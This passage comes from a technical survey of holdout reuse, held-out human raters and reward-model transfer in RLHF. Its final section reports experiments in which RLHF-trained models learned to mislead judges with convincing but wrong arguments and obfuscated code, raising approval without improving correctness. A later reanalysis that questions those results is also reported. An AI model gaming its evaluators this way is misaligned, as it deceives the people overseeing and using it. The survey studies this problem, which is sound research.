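Their solution is an algorithm called Thresholdout, which stands between the analyst and the holdout:

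1. The analyst, who can study the training set freely, asks about some average, such as a classifier's accuracy.
2. The algorithm computes this average on the training set and on the holdout. If the two differ by less than a threshold, to which it adds random noise, it returns the training average.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout average with some noise added, and subtracts one from a fixed budget.
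4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

If a result holds up, the analyst learns only that, which reveals very little about the holdout. Noise in the other answers limits what they reveal about any single example. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting. Dwork and colleagues also proved that the number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the number of answers that reveal overfitting grows more slowly than the square of that size.

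The guarantee requires a lot of data, however. With the constants in the proof, answering 20 questions to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence and a budget of one, would require about 4.5 million independent examples. Dwork and colleagues say these settings aren't meant for direct use, and they used much looser ones in their experiment.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, solved a narrower problem. Companies such as Kaggle run contests in which teams repeatedly submit predictions and see their scores on a public leaderboard. Kaggle calculates those scores from one part of the test data and bases the final ranking on another part, which it keeps private. Blum and Hardt wanted the public scores to be trustworthy too, so their method, the Ladder, stores each team's best score so far. When a new submission beats that score by more than a set margin, the team sees the new score,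 rounded to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise it sees its previous best again. Teams therefore can't learn from small fluctuations, which are mostly noise.

With an ordinary leaderboard, the worst-case error grows with the square root of the number of submissions, so going from 10 submissions to 1,000 can make it ten times larger. Under the Ladder, the same increase raises the bound on the error by less than half. Blum and Hardt also simulated an attack in which a team submits random guesses, keeps those that get more than half the labels right, and submits their majority vote. On an ordinary leaderboard with 4,000 labels, the majority vote soon scored far better than chance, though it was still no better than chance on other data. Under the Ladder, the bias in the score stayed small.

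They then applied the Ladder to 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest, and the ranking hardly changed. This shows the method does little harm in ordinary use. The test couldn't show much benefit, because the contest had little overfitting to begin with.

### What changes when the holdout is made of people

Unlike test-set labels, which stay fixed, held-out raters have to judge new responses for each version of a system, so every use costs about as much as the first. But raters also make different random errors each time, so a developer who reuses a panel mainly risks fitting the system to its members' stable preferences. Raters who see many versions of a system may also get used to its style and stop reacting as new users would.

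Thresholdout could work with raters if both groups judged the same new responses. The developer would see the training raters' win rate, and would see the held-out raters' win rate only if the two differed by more than the threshold. The reward model's score couldn't replace the training raters, because it adds errors of its own. The guarantee also assumes independent examples, and two judgments by one person aren't independent, so on a cautious reading the 4.5 million examples would have to come from 4.5 million different people.

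The Ladder is easier to adapt. Someone outside the development team could run the panel and report a new win rate only when it clearly beats the previous best. Small panels would still be a problem, because *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a weakness in the Ladder that leads to severe overfitting when the sample is small. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the amount of data needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts one contestant controls. Five teams in a company that shared one panel and told each other their results would be in a similar position, and would need about five times as many judgments.

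Neither method does anything about shared errors, since both protect the holdout only as a sample of its population.

### What happened to heavily used test sets

These results describe the worst case. Researchers who measured the overfitting caused by years of reuse found surprisingly little.

For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labeled images that researchers had used to compare models for almost ten years. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the newest models lost the least. They should have lost the most if researchers had been overfitting to the old test sets. Each point of improvement on the old test set corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new one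 for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet, so the equivalent of the transfer fraction was above 1. The models' ranking hardly changed. Recht and colleagues could not rule out a form of overfitting that lowered every model's accuracy by about the same amount.

They suspected that the drop came from how people had selected the images. For the new ImageNet test set, at least ten crowdworkers looked at each candidate image, and the researchers recorded what share of them said it matched its label. They then built three versions of the test set from the same candidates, using a different rule each time to select images based on these shares. All the labels were correct, but average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original test set with one rule and 2.1 points higher with another. That 14-point difference was larger than the spread in accuracy among nearly all the modern models they tested.

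Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the accuracy drop to noise in the share of workers who approved each image. Recht and colleagues had matched new images to old ones with similar shares. With so few workers per image, some candidates earned a high share by luck. The original images had already passed a selection for quality, so their high shares were more often deserved. When Engstrom and colleagues showed each image to 40 new workers, the average share was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones, although the new ones had originally been slightly ahead. After correcting for this, only about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. The new workers served as held-out raters, and their judgments showed that the selection of new images had rewarded luck in a few earlier judgments.

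Kaggle's private scores allow a broader check, because the public and private data usually come from the same random split. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 contests, some with tens of thousands of submissions. In most contests, the two agreed closely. The best submissions showed some signs of overfitting, but the effect was typically less than one percentage point of accuracy. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), which looks back on 15 years of contests, also finds that the two scores generally move together, though with considerable variance.

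The exceptions are more relevant to human panels. Nearly all the contests with large gaps had very small test sets or a split that wasn't random. One had about 4,000 test examples, but they were brain recordings from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest at least 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum to protect against overfitting from reuse, and few panels of held-out raters come close to that.

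There are other reasons not to assume that raters can be reused as safely as image labels. Recht and colleagues suggest that contestants may avoid overfitting because they respond only to clear improvements, as the Ladder does, or because the models they can realistically build are quite similar. A developer who tunes a chatbot's tone to please a panel has far more freedom and is not limited by fixed correct answers.

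### How many raters

Suppose a developer wants to know how often people prefer a new system to an old one. With *N* independent judgments and a true rate near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 0.98/√*N*, so 2,000 judgments give plus or minus 2.2 percentage points. But if 20 people supplied those judgments, they aren't independent, because someone who likes the new system's style will tend to prefer it again and again. The usual correction gives an effective sample size:

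$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here *m* is the number of judgments per rater and ρ is the correlation between two judgments by the same rater. Even a ρ of 0.05 means that if each rater judged a very large number of pairs, the new system's win rate would vary between raters with a standard deviation of about 11 points, so it would be normal for one rater to prefer the new system 40% of the time and another 60%.

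With ρ at 0.05, 20 raters who each give 100 judgments provide only about 336 effective judgments, and the margin of error is 5.3 points. If 100 raters each give 20 judgments, the total is the same, but the effective number is about 1,026 and the margin is 3.1 points. Asking the 20 raters for more judgments hardly helps, because even an unlimited number from each would provide at most 20/0.05, or 400, effective judgments, and the margin would be at least 4.9 points.

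The table shows how many raters a developer would need for different margins, again with ρ at 0.05.

| Margin of error | 1 judgment per rater | 20 judgments per rater | 100 judgments per rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±5 points | 385 | 38 | 23 |
| ±3 points | 1,068 | 105 | 64 |
| ±2 points | 2,401 | 235 | 143 |
| ±1 point | 9,604 | 937 | 572 |

By this arithmetic, getting 10,000 effective judgments would take 975 raters making 20 judgments each. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 as the minimum number of test examples. If the recordings in the contest with seven people had the same correlation, its effective sample size would have been about 135.

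The results depend heavily on ρ, which a developer has to estimate from the panel's own data. For 20 raters with 100 judgments each, the margin is 3.1 points if ρ is 0.01 and 10 points if ρ is 0.2. The formula leaves out a second kind of correlation. If every rater judges the same 100 pairs of responses, a few unusual pairs can sway the result, so it is better to give different raters different prompts.

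Measuring a transfer fraction is harder than measuring a win rate. In the earlier example, training raters preferred the new system 70% of the time and held-out raters 62%, for a transfer fraction of 0.6. With the panel of 20, the held-out gain of 12 points has a margin of error of about 5 points, so the fraction could be anywhere from 0.34 to 0.86. With the panel of 100, the range is 0.45 to 0.75. Both ranges treat the 70% as exact and would be wider if it also came from a limited sample.

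None of these margins includes group error. A developer can account for it by applying the same formula to pools instead of raters.

### The cost of picking a winner

Developers often save checkpoints, which are copies of a model from different stages of training, and choose one to release. Suppose that 20 checkpoints are equally good and that a panel of 20 raters gives 2,000 judgments on each. Each measured win rate has a standard error of about 2.7 points. The highest of 20 independent normal values is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's measured rate will be about 5 points too high. With 100 raters who give 20 judgments each, it will be about 3 points too high. This is the optimizer's curse again, now affecting estimates from held-out raters. If some checkpoints are truly better than others, the inflation is smaller.

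These figures assume that the errors for different checkpoints are independent, which would require a new panel for each checkpoint. If the same 20 people judge all the checkpoints, their general liking for the new system raises or lowers every score together and doesn't affect which checkpoint wins. If that liking accounts for all of the correlation within raters, the inflation falls from 5 points to about 2. If the raters' tastes also favor particular checkpoints, the inflation will be between those two figures. Using one panel therefore makes the comparison between checkpoints more reliable, but the panel's general liking still affects the winner's score, so that score is no more representative of other people's opinions.

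A version of the Ladder for this panel would also have to allow for the correlation between judgments. Blum and Hardt offer a variant that sets the margin at about one standard error of the difference between two submissions, which is 3.9 points for the 20 raters if the errors for two checkpoints are independent. A developer who treated the 2,000 judgments as independent would set the margin at 1.6 points and report many improvements that were only noise.

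Selection can inflate public rankings in the same way. Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks models by users' votes between anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes how a company could test several private variants of a model there and publish only the best. In a simulation, a weaker family of models overtook a stronger one because its developer submitted several variants and the competitor submitted only one. Part of such a lead can be real, since some variants are better than others, but part of it is luck in the votes.

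The simplest remedy is a second panel that judges only the chosen checkpoint. The developer has to accept its result, because trying the runner-up after a disappointing result would make the second panel part of the selection.

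## Experiments that showed trained models to new raters

A developer can measure the transfer fraction directly by training a system on one group's judgments and having another group judge the result. Researchers have rarely done this with human raters. The best-known attempt is a short experiment in the 2022 InstructGPT paper, and most later work measures only how well a reward model predicts new people's choices. An older experiment on language datasets shows how badly a model can do on data from people who didn't contribute to its training data.

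### New people who write the questions

In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant examined three datasets written by crowdworkers. OpenBookQA contains multiple-choice questions based on scientific facts, and CommonsenseQA contains questions about everyday knowledge. MNLI contains pairs of sentences, and the task is to classify whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. A few people wrote most of the questions in the first two datasets, and one worker wrote 24% of OpenBookQA.

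The researchers trained BERT, a strong language model at the time, and tested it on examples written by five people whose work was not in the training data. They repeated this for five different groups of five people, each time comparing BERT's accuracy with its accuracy on a random split of the same size. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was lower for every group, by 12 to 23 points. The test sets were small (roughly 44 to 131 questions), but chance is unlikely to explain large drops in all five groups.

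The other datasets gave mixed results. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy fell by 6 and 10 points for two groups and rose by 2 to 7 points for the other three, but repeated runs varied so much that most of these changes could be noise. On MNLI, the changes ranged from a 5-point drop to a 3-point gain.

Lower accuracy could also mean that the new people wrote harder questions. Geva and colleagues checked this with the five most productive workers in each dataset. They tested BERT on one worker's examples, then moved 10%, 20% or 30% of those examples into the training set and removed the same number of other examples. If the questions were just hard, training on a few of them should make little difference. Accuracy on the rest rose quickly, by 10 to 20 points, for all five workers in both OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. BERT could answer these questions but had lacked training examples from the same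 worker, although the test doesn't separate the effect of a worker's phrasing from that of their choice of subjects. On MNLI, which has about 400,000 examples by 380 people, accuracy barely changed.

BERT could also recognize the writers. The researchers trained it to identify which of the five most productive workers, if any, had written an example. They scored it by F1, which combines the share of a worker's examples that the model finds with how often it is right when it names that worker. The scores, out of a possible 1, were between 0.76 and 0.91 on CommonsenseQA and below 0.5 on MNLI.

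These people wrote the examples, whereas a rater in RLHF usually only chooses between responses that a model has written. Each choice between two responses conveys at most one bit of information, far less than a written question, which reflects many of its author's habits. We should therefore expect a much smaller drop when the new people are raters.

### InstructGPT's held-out labelers

Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group of labelers who produced none of the training data. They came from the same vendors as the 40 or so training labelers but didn't take the screening test those labelers had passed. Both groups compared answers from several models with those of a baseline that had only learned to imitate the training labelers. The prompts came from customers who were not represented in the training data.

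The held-out labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, the model it was built from, at about the same rate as the training labelers did, so the transfer fraction was close to 1. In the main evaluation, labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time and to the imitation-only baseline 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that their models weren't simply overfitting to the training labelers' preferences, though they called the experiment preliminary.

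That conclusion holds for individual error. But whenever many people's choices train the reward model, the simple model of ratings predicts nearly the same result even if much of the gain isn't real.

Some of InstructGPT's gain was real. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods, it gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. On tasks that required it to stick to a supplied text, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But labelers produced the 21% and 41% figures, and Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers tend to miss factual errors.

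During training, labelers put helpfulness first when it conflicted with other goals, but for the final evaluations the researchers told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. A policy that had exploited the original emphasis on helpfulness might therefore have lost some of its advantage with either group of labelers.

Ouyang and colleagues then used cross-validation to test how well reward models predict the choices of new people. They divided their training labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time, using three random seeds for each combination. The models predicted the choices of labelers in their training groups with 72.4% accuracy and those of labelers in the omitted group with 69.6%. Guessing would give 50%, so accuracy above chance fell from 22.4 points to 19.6, meaning the models kept about 87% of it with new labelers. Taking the paper's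 margins of error at face value, that share could be anywhere from about 83% to 92%.

Labelers agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time, so the reward model predicted the choices of labelers whose ratings it was trained on about as well as another labeler would have. Its accuracy was 3 points lower for labelers whose ratings it was not trained on. The separate held-out group, who had not taken the screening test, agreed with each other more often, at 77.3%, so there is no sign that skipping the test made them careless.

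But the 87% describes how well reward models predict choices between existing responses, so it isn't a transfer fraction. Training a policy favors the responses that score highest, and these may be the ones whose scores depend most on the training labelers' tastes. A full cross-validation would train a separate policy on each set of four groups and ask the omitted group to judge it. This would take five training runs, and Ouyang and colleagues cross-validated only the reward models.

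The test of the policy itself has two further limits. The two groups of raters came from the same vendors, so they may have had group errors in common. The KL penalty also kept the policy fairly close to its starting model, so the experiment measured transfer after only a moderate amount of optimization. It doesn't show whether the transfer fraction would have stayed near 1 if training had pushed the score much higher.

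### From a reward model's score to people's votes

A trained model can disappoint even people who agree with the training raters, because the reward model may predict those raters' preferences wrongly. The developers of another assistant, with 52 billion parameters, measured this in 2022. They saved snapshots of the model during training, then had crowdworkers talk to two at a time and choose the better reply at each turn. From these choices they calculated Elo scores, a chess rating scale on which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. They also calculated the Elo scores that the reward model predicted.

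The snapshots improved a good deal during training, but by significantly less than the reward model had predicted. The developers considered three explanations:

- In training, the policy wrote one reply at the end of an existing conversation, whereas in the test it took part in the whole conversation. The reward model may have been accurate only for the first kind.
- Differences in score may not add up. If A beats B by two points and B beats C by two points, A may beat C by less than four.
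- The reward model may have overrated the policy's replies, as it would if the policy had learned to exploit it.

To separate these explanations, they used the reward model to score the crowdworkers' actual conversations. This alone removed a significant part of the gap, so the change in conversations was a major cause. Next they had the reward model choose a winner in each comparison and recalculated the Elo scores from those choices. That made little difference, which counts against the second explanation. The remaining gap was between the reward model's choices and people's choices about the same replies.

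A developer who only divided the crowdworkers' gain by the predicted gain would have attributed all of this to exploitation. The test also didn't compare the training crowdworkers with new ones, so it provides no evidence about the tastes of particular raters.

The reward model was also less accurate on better responses. It agreed with crowdworkers on 74% of comparisons between replies from early models but on only 67% of those from the newest ones. To address this, the developers kept collecting comparisons of new replies and retraining. In a controlled test with equal amounts of data, crowdworkers preferred a policy whose reward model had learned partly from comparisons of newer replies. This is a good use of fresh judgments, but judgments used for training can no longer serve as a held-out check.

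Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) ran a broader version of the experiment in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. They used each of nine popular reward models to tune the same language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The language model generated 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and the researchers paired the response that the reward model scored highest with another of the 16. They then trained the language model on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred response in each pair more likely relative to the other, without a separate reinforcement learning stage.

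The nine tuned models differed only in which reward model had chosen the pairs. The researchers put them on Chatbot Arena for six days in September 2024, along with three untuned models for comparison. Users cast 12,190 votes without knowing which model had written each answer.

| Model | Arena score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned with Athene-RM-70B | 1216 | 1206–1226 |
| Tuned with Athene-RM-8B | 1209 | 1199–1219 |
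| Tuned with InternLM2-7B-Reward | 1204 | 1194–1212 |
| Tuned with Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 1200 | 1191–1209 |
| Tuned with ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 1189 | 1181–1198 |
| **Untuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct** | 1178 | 1168–1187 |
| Tuned with Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1176 | 1166–1185 |
| Tuned with Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1173 | 1163–1182 |
| Tuned with InternLM2-20B-Reward | 1173 | 1163–1182 |
| Tuned with Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 1172 | 1163–1180 |

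Only four of the nine tuned models were clearly better than the untuned model they started from. Four others scored slightly below it, but those differences could be due to chance. The best model scored 38 points above the untuned one, a win rate of about 55% against it. On average, tuning raised the score by 12 points, which corresponds to a win rate of about 52%.

Each of the nine reward models steered training toward the answers it scored highest, so each trained model should have improved by its own reward model's scores. Voters saw no improvement in about half of the trained models. The transfer fraction can't be calculated from this experiment without knowing how much improvement the original training raters would have seen. The results also don't show whether the failures came from those raters' preferences or from errors in the reward models. Four of the researchers had helped to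 develop Athene, the source of the two most successful reward models, but the blind voting limits how much that could have mattered.

Votes measure approval, which may not match correctness. When Frick and colleagues tested the reward models on pairs with one right and one wrong answer, InternLM2-20B-Reward chose the right one 63% of the time and InternLM2-7B-Reward 60%. Yet the model tuned with the 7B reward model scored 31 points higher with voters than the one tuned with the 20B.

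The researchers ran this experiment to find out which easy-to-run tests of a reward model predict how much people will like the resulting policy. The best predictor was accuracy on individual human choices, with a correlation that reached 0.77. A reward model's accuracy at ranking whole language models had almost no predictive value. Scores on a reward model's weakest categories of prompt also tended to be more informative than its average score, perhaps because a policy can exploit any area where the reward model is weak.

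With only nine models, however, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also compared many measures and categories, so the highest correlation probably overstates the true one. *PEBS* (2026), a paper on correcting for differences in how raters use a scale, cites a benchmark of personal preferences in which the rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the resulting policy's accuracy was only 0.08 to 0.31. Cross-validating a reward model on new people, as in the InstructGPT paper, may therefore reveal little about how those people would judge the policy.

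### Reward models for people outside the training group

Since 2025, much of the work on unfamiliar raters has had a different purpose. It treats differences between people as preferences to satisfy and tries to adapt a reward model to each new person. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, describe the score that user *i* would give a response *y* to a prompt *x* as a weighted sum:

$$r_i(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{B} w_{ik}\, R_k(x,y)$$

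All users share the same *B* functions *R_k*, which are learned from the users in the training group. Each user has their own weights *w_ik*. For a new user, the method keeps the functions fixed and learns only the weights, which takes just a few comparisons. For example, if one function rewards detail and another rewards brevity, a few choices may be enough to show which the new user values more.

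Barreto and colleagues use a similar sum, but allow negative weights to represent people who dislike what others like. They created 120 simulated raters who judged responses by four features: helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction following. In the first scenario, most raters judged mainly by one feature. Because the four features usually favored the same response, an ordinary reward model, which ignores individual differences, predicted two of the three held-out users reasonably well, and adapting it to them helped little.

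In the second scenario, the researchers matched each group of raters that liked one feature and disliked another with a group that had the opposite tastes. The ordinary reward model's accuracy on the same held-out users fell to chance. A model that distinguished between raters during training and then adapted to each held-out user did about as well as before.

This helps explain the small drop in InstructGPT's cross-validation. A pooled reward model transfers well to a new person who resembles the average of the training group, and most people hired for the same job with the same instructions probably do. It could transfer much worse on topics that divide people, and Ouyang and colleagues say such cases need more work.

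Barreto and colleagues also ran a leave-one-out test in which eight existing reward models served as raters. They trained a model on seven raters and adapted it to the eighth. With enough examples from the eighth, the adapted model matched or beat the ordinary reward model. But the researchers had first removed every comparison on which the raters largely agreed, so the test shows how adaptation helps with disputed cases but doesn't measure how common they are.

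None of these held-out raters was a person, and Bose and colleagues explain why that is hard to avoid. Researchers can hold out some users' recorded choices to test a reward model. But to test a policy, they would need those users to judge the new responses it writes, and the people whose choices make up an old dataset are no longer available. Researchers therefore use AI judges, but Bose and colleagues warn that these tend to favor dominant preferences over those of minorities.

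The structure of the data causes difficulties too. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) has one of the most careful designs, with four sets of data:

| Set | Users | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Original | Original |
| Validation | Original | New |
| Calibration | New | Original |
| Test | New | New |

The validation and test sets both have new prompts, but the test set also has new users, so a reward model that does well on the validation set and badly on the test set has learned particular people's tastes. The paper uses the calibration set to learn each new user's weights before the test. A developer looking for feedback exploitation would skip that step to keep the new users held out. The design also requires several people to judge the same prompts, so the paper could not directly use PRISM, a dataset of conversations with about 1,500 participants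 who did not share prompts.

A test on new raters can still miss individual differences if it averages their ratings before scoring the model. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) compares results for annotators seen and not seen in training, but two of its measures first average the ratings of each text. Those two measures therefore test whether a model can predict a group's average opinion, which is easier than predicting any one member's.

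Two benchmarks from 2026 indicate how far current reward models are from handling varied preferences. In one, *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026), an AI model wrote two answers to each user's question, one that met the user's requirements and one that avoided them. Human checkers gave both kinds high marks for factual accuracy, but for meeting the user's requirements, the first kind averaged almost 5 out of 5 and the second about 1.5. The best reward model chose the right answer 75.94% of the time in its best category. It didn't see the user's history, so it could choose correctly only when the user wanted what people generally want, or when the rejected answer was slightly worse overall, as the checkers' marks suggest it often was.

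*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) puts the user's preference in the prompt, for instance by asking for a precise legal definition or an explanation suited to teenagers. The best of 24 reward models chose correctly between two responses 69.97% of the time and among four responses 49.27% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. Because the prompts stated what the user wanted, these errors have little to do with who supplied the training ratings. A reward model can therefore do poorly with new raters because it misjudges which response fits the request, or because it has learned other people's tastes.

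### Two pools judging the same responses

Comparing whole pools of people requires a dataset in which both pools judged the same responses and each judgment can be traced to the person who gave it. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) used two of the few such datasets. In MultiPref, two crowdworkers and two experts judged each of 10,461 comparisons between six language models. In MT-Bench, the benchmark's creators and a group of recruited experts judged some of the same answers, also from six models.

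The two experts on a MultiPref comparison disagreed with each other half the time, so the "expert view" often depends on how one resolves their disagreements. Jha avoided this by using only the 2,885 comparisons on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too. The experts and the crowdworkers chose opposite winners in 9.2% of these comparisons and gave different verdicts in 23.6%, including cases where only one side called a tie. The figures for MT-Bench were 8.5% and 30.5%. The two groups probably disagree more on the comparisons he left out, which are harder.

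Yet both pools ranked the six models in the same order on both datasets. Switching from experts to crowdworkers changed the models' win rates on MultiPref by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points. The order stayed the same partly by luck, because only one pair of adjacent models was far enough apart to be unlikely to swap. The closest two models were 0.8 points apart and had a 38% chance of swapping ranks. Jha estimates that switching pools would change the order of at least one pair 28% of the time with six models, 86% of the time with ten and almost always with twenty.

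A developer comparing a new system with an old one needs to know how much the gap between two models changes when the rater pool changes. The standard deviation of that change was 2.6 points. If that holds elsewhere, a gain of 12 points would usually stay within about 5 points of that figure with another pool, but a gain of 3 could easily disappear. Group error in RLHF is probably at least this large, because the six models weren't trained to please one of these pools in particular. Training a policy to please one pool would have rewarded it for finding the points on which the pools differ.

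Replacing the second pool with an AI judge doesn't solve the problem. All three judges that Jha tested agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by 4 to 7 points. One possible reason, which he did not test, is that developers train such models largely on crowdworkers' preferences.

The table lists how much carried over to new people, or to substitutes for them, in each experiment.

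| Experiment | Who was new | What it measured | What carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* | Writers of test questions | Accuracy of a trained model | 12 to 23 points lower on OpenBookQA; mixed on two other datasets |
| Ouyang and colleagues, held-out labelers | Unscreened people from the same vendors | Preference for the trained policy | About the same as with training labelers |
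| Ouyang and colleagues, cross-validation | One-fifth of the training labelers at a time | Accuracy of the reward model | About 87% of accuracy above chance |
| Snapshots of a 52-billion-parameter assistant | Crowdworkers, not compared with training raters | Policy's Elo gain against the reward model's prediction | Significantly less than predicted, partly because the conversations differed |
| Frick and colleagues | Chatbot Arena voters | Votes for nine tuned policies | Clear gains for four; none detectable for the rest |
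| Barreto and colleagues | Simulated users and other reward models | Accuracy of the reward model | Good when raters mostly agreed; chance when they were opposed, unless the model adapted |
| Jha | A second pool of people | Verdicts on existing models | Same ranking of six models; opposite winners in about 9% of comparisons |

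## Experiments on whether misleading outputs work on new people

Held-out labelers preferred InstructGPT about as often as the training labelers did, but their votes couldn't show how much of that preference the answers deserved. In a few other experiments, the researchers knew the right answer or what a manipulative system was trying to make people do, so they could see whether an exploit worked on people who had played no part in training.

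### Wrong answers that new judges approved

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained two small language models with reinforcement learning. People then judged the models' outputs from before and after training, on tasks with answer keys.

The first task was reading comprehension. Each item in the QuALITY dataset has a passage of about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,700 words), a question and four possible answers. Three to five readers with no time limit had determined the correct answer. Wen and colleagues kept only the correct answer and the most popular wrong one, and the model had to pick one and argue for it. In the second task, a model wrote Python programs for problems from the APPS dataset. A program counted as correct if it passed all of the problem's unit tests (34 on average), each of which runs the program on one input and checks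 the result.

For the reading task, the researchers tried a task-specific reward model trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments in an earlier experiment, and a general one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. There weren't enough human judgments of programs to train a reward model for the programming task, so they rewarded any program that passed its problem's two simplest unit tests.

The researchers hired 45 readers through the freelancing site Upwork and 20 students of computer science or electronic engineering. After a practice round they kept 35 readers and 10 students, dropping people who were careless or who tended to agree with whatever the model argued. The readers could see the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The students had ten minutes and could run the program on tests of their own. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. The judges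 didn't know whether an output came from before or after training, and nobody judged the same question twice.

| Reward used in training | Change in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong outputs approved | Judges who did worse after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 71% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 76% |
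| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% | 90% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The figures for wrong outputs cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so they compare judges' reactions to equally wrong answers. With the task-specific reward model, the judges ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing.

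If correctness stayed exactly the same, the changes in approval and error rate imply that judges in the task-specific case wrongly approved about 11 more outputs in every hundred and wrongly rejected about 5 more. In the other two cases, essentially all the additional errors were wrong approvals.

An outside panel's approval rose by 6 to 14 points, but almost none of that gain came from more correct answers. A developer without the answer keys would probably have concluded that training had worked.

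The judges' comments help explain what changed. Before training, the reading model sometimes argued for one answer and ended up defending the other, and some of the evidence it made up was nonsensical or irrelevant. After training, its arguments were consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing, including statistics in one case. The programming model's code became harder to follow after training, with fewer helper functions, so the students relied more on their own tests, and wrong programs often passed all of them. In one example, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the official tests but every test the student wrote, while the earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests but failed the student's first one. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds on average, compared with 540), so they weren't putting in less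 effort.

The readers were held-out raters from a different pool than the people whose judgments trained both reward models. They were recruited differently and given different instructions. The exploit therefore can't have depended only on the tastes of particular training raters or the habits of one pool.

The students were less independent of the training. Before choosing the programming reward, Wen and colleagues ran a pilot in which their own subjects wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The researchers designed the reward to imitate this. It correlated with the students' verdicts at 0.59, nearly as well as the students' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63) and better than true correctness did (0.49). The model never trained on the students' verdicts or on the tests they wrote during the study, but its reward copied their method of checking. The largest rise in approval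 therefore came from the least independent group of judges, which had only ten members.

We can't calculate a transfer fraction for any of these cases, because the people behind the reward models never judged the trained models' outputs.

The time limit probably mattered a good deal. A passage takes about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary speed, so a judge with three minutes could read perhaps a fifth of it. The readers who made the answer key had no time limit, which suggests that the error is common to hurried judges rather than to all readers. A held-out pool with an hour per question might have noticed that the answers were wrong. But the readers who made the answer key hadn't seen the model's arguments, so the experiment doesn't show how well judges with more time would have resisted them.

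Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness and repeated the human evaluation on 160 of the 250 questions. This time correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. The judges' tendency to approve wrong outputs also increased much less. The flawed rewards were therefore an important cause of the misleading outputs, which reinforcement learning alone doesn't explain.

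### What a review of the code found

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reran part of the experiment with the original code because they wanted to build on it. They reproduced the training result for the general reward model, in which the reward model's score rose and accuracy fell slightly. But the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. Even the published starting model chose B for 88.5% of questions.

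Chandna and colleagues traced this to the training code, which cut each story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average passage. They gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions and asked whether the shortened one still contained enough information to answer the question. The answer was no for 88.6% of the training questions and 86.4% of the validation questions. The reward models' input contained the question, the two answers and the model's argument, but none of the story, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it.

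On this account, the model learned to persuade because it usually couldn't learn to give correct answers. In the simple model of ratings, the missing text removed most of the differences in quality that the reward could detect, so training acted mainly on errors in the ratings.

Chandna and colleagues then fixed the setup. They gave the full story to both the language model and the reward model, switched to Llama-3.1-8B, which can handle longer texts, and had it reason before answering. They also rewrote the reward model's prompt. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%. The reward model's score rose in both experiments.

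Chandna and colleagues also ran a version that kept the new model and prompts but restored the shortened stories and the uninformed reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance but didn't fall. They count this as the absence of reward hacking, which they define here as a rising score with falling accuracy. That definition is narrow, because a score that rises while accuracy stays flat is also inflated. The run also conflicts with their statement that the missing text was entirely responsible for the original exploitation, because accuracy didn't fall when the flaw was restored. The change of model or prompts must have mattered as well, so the original result looks fragile.

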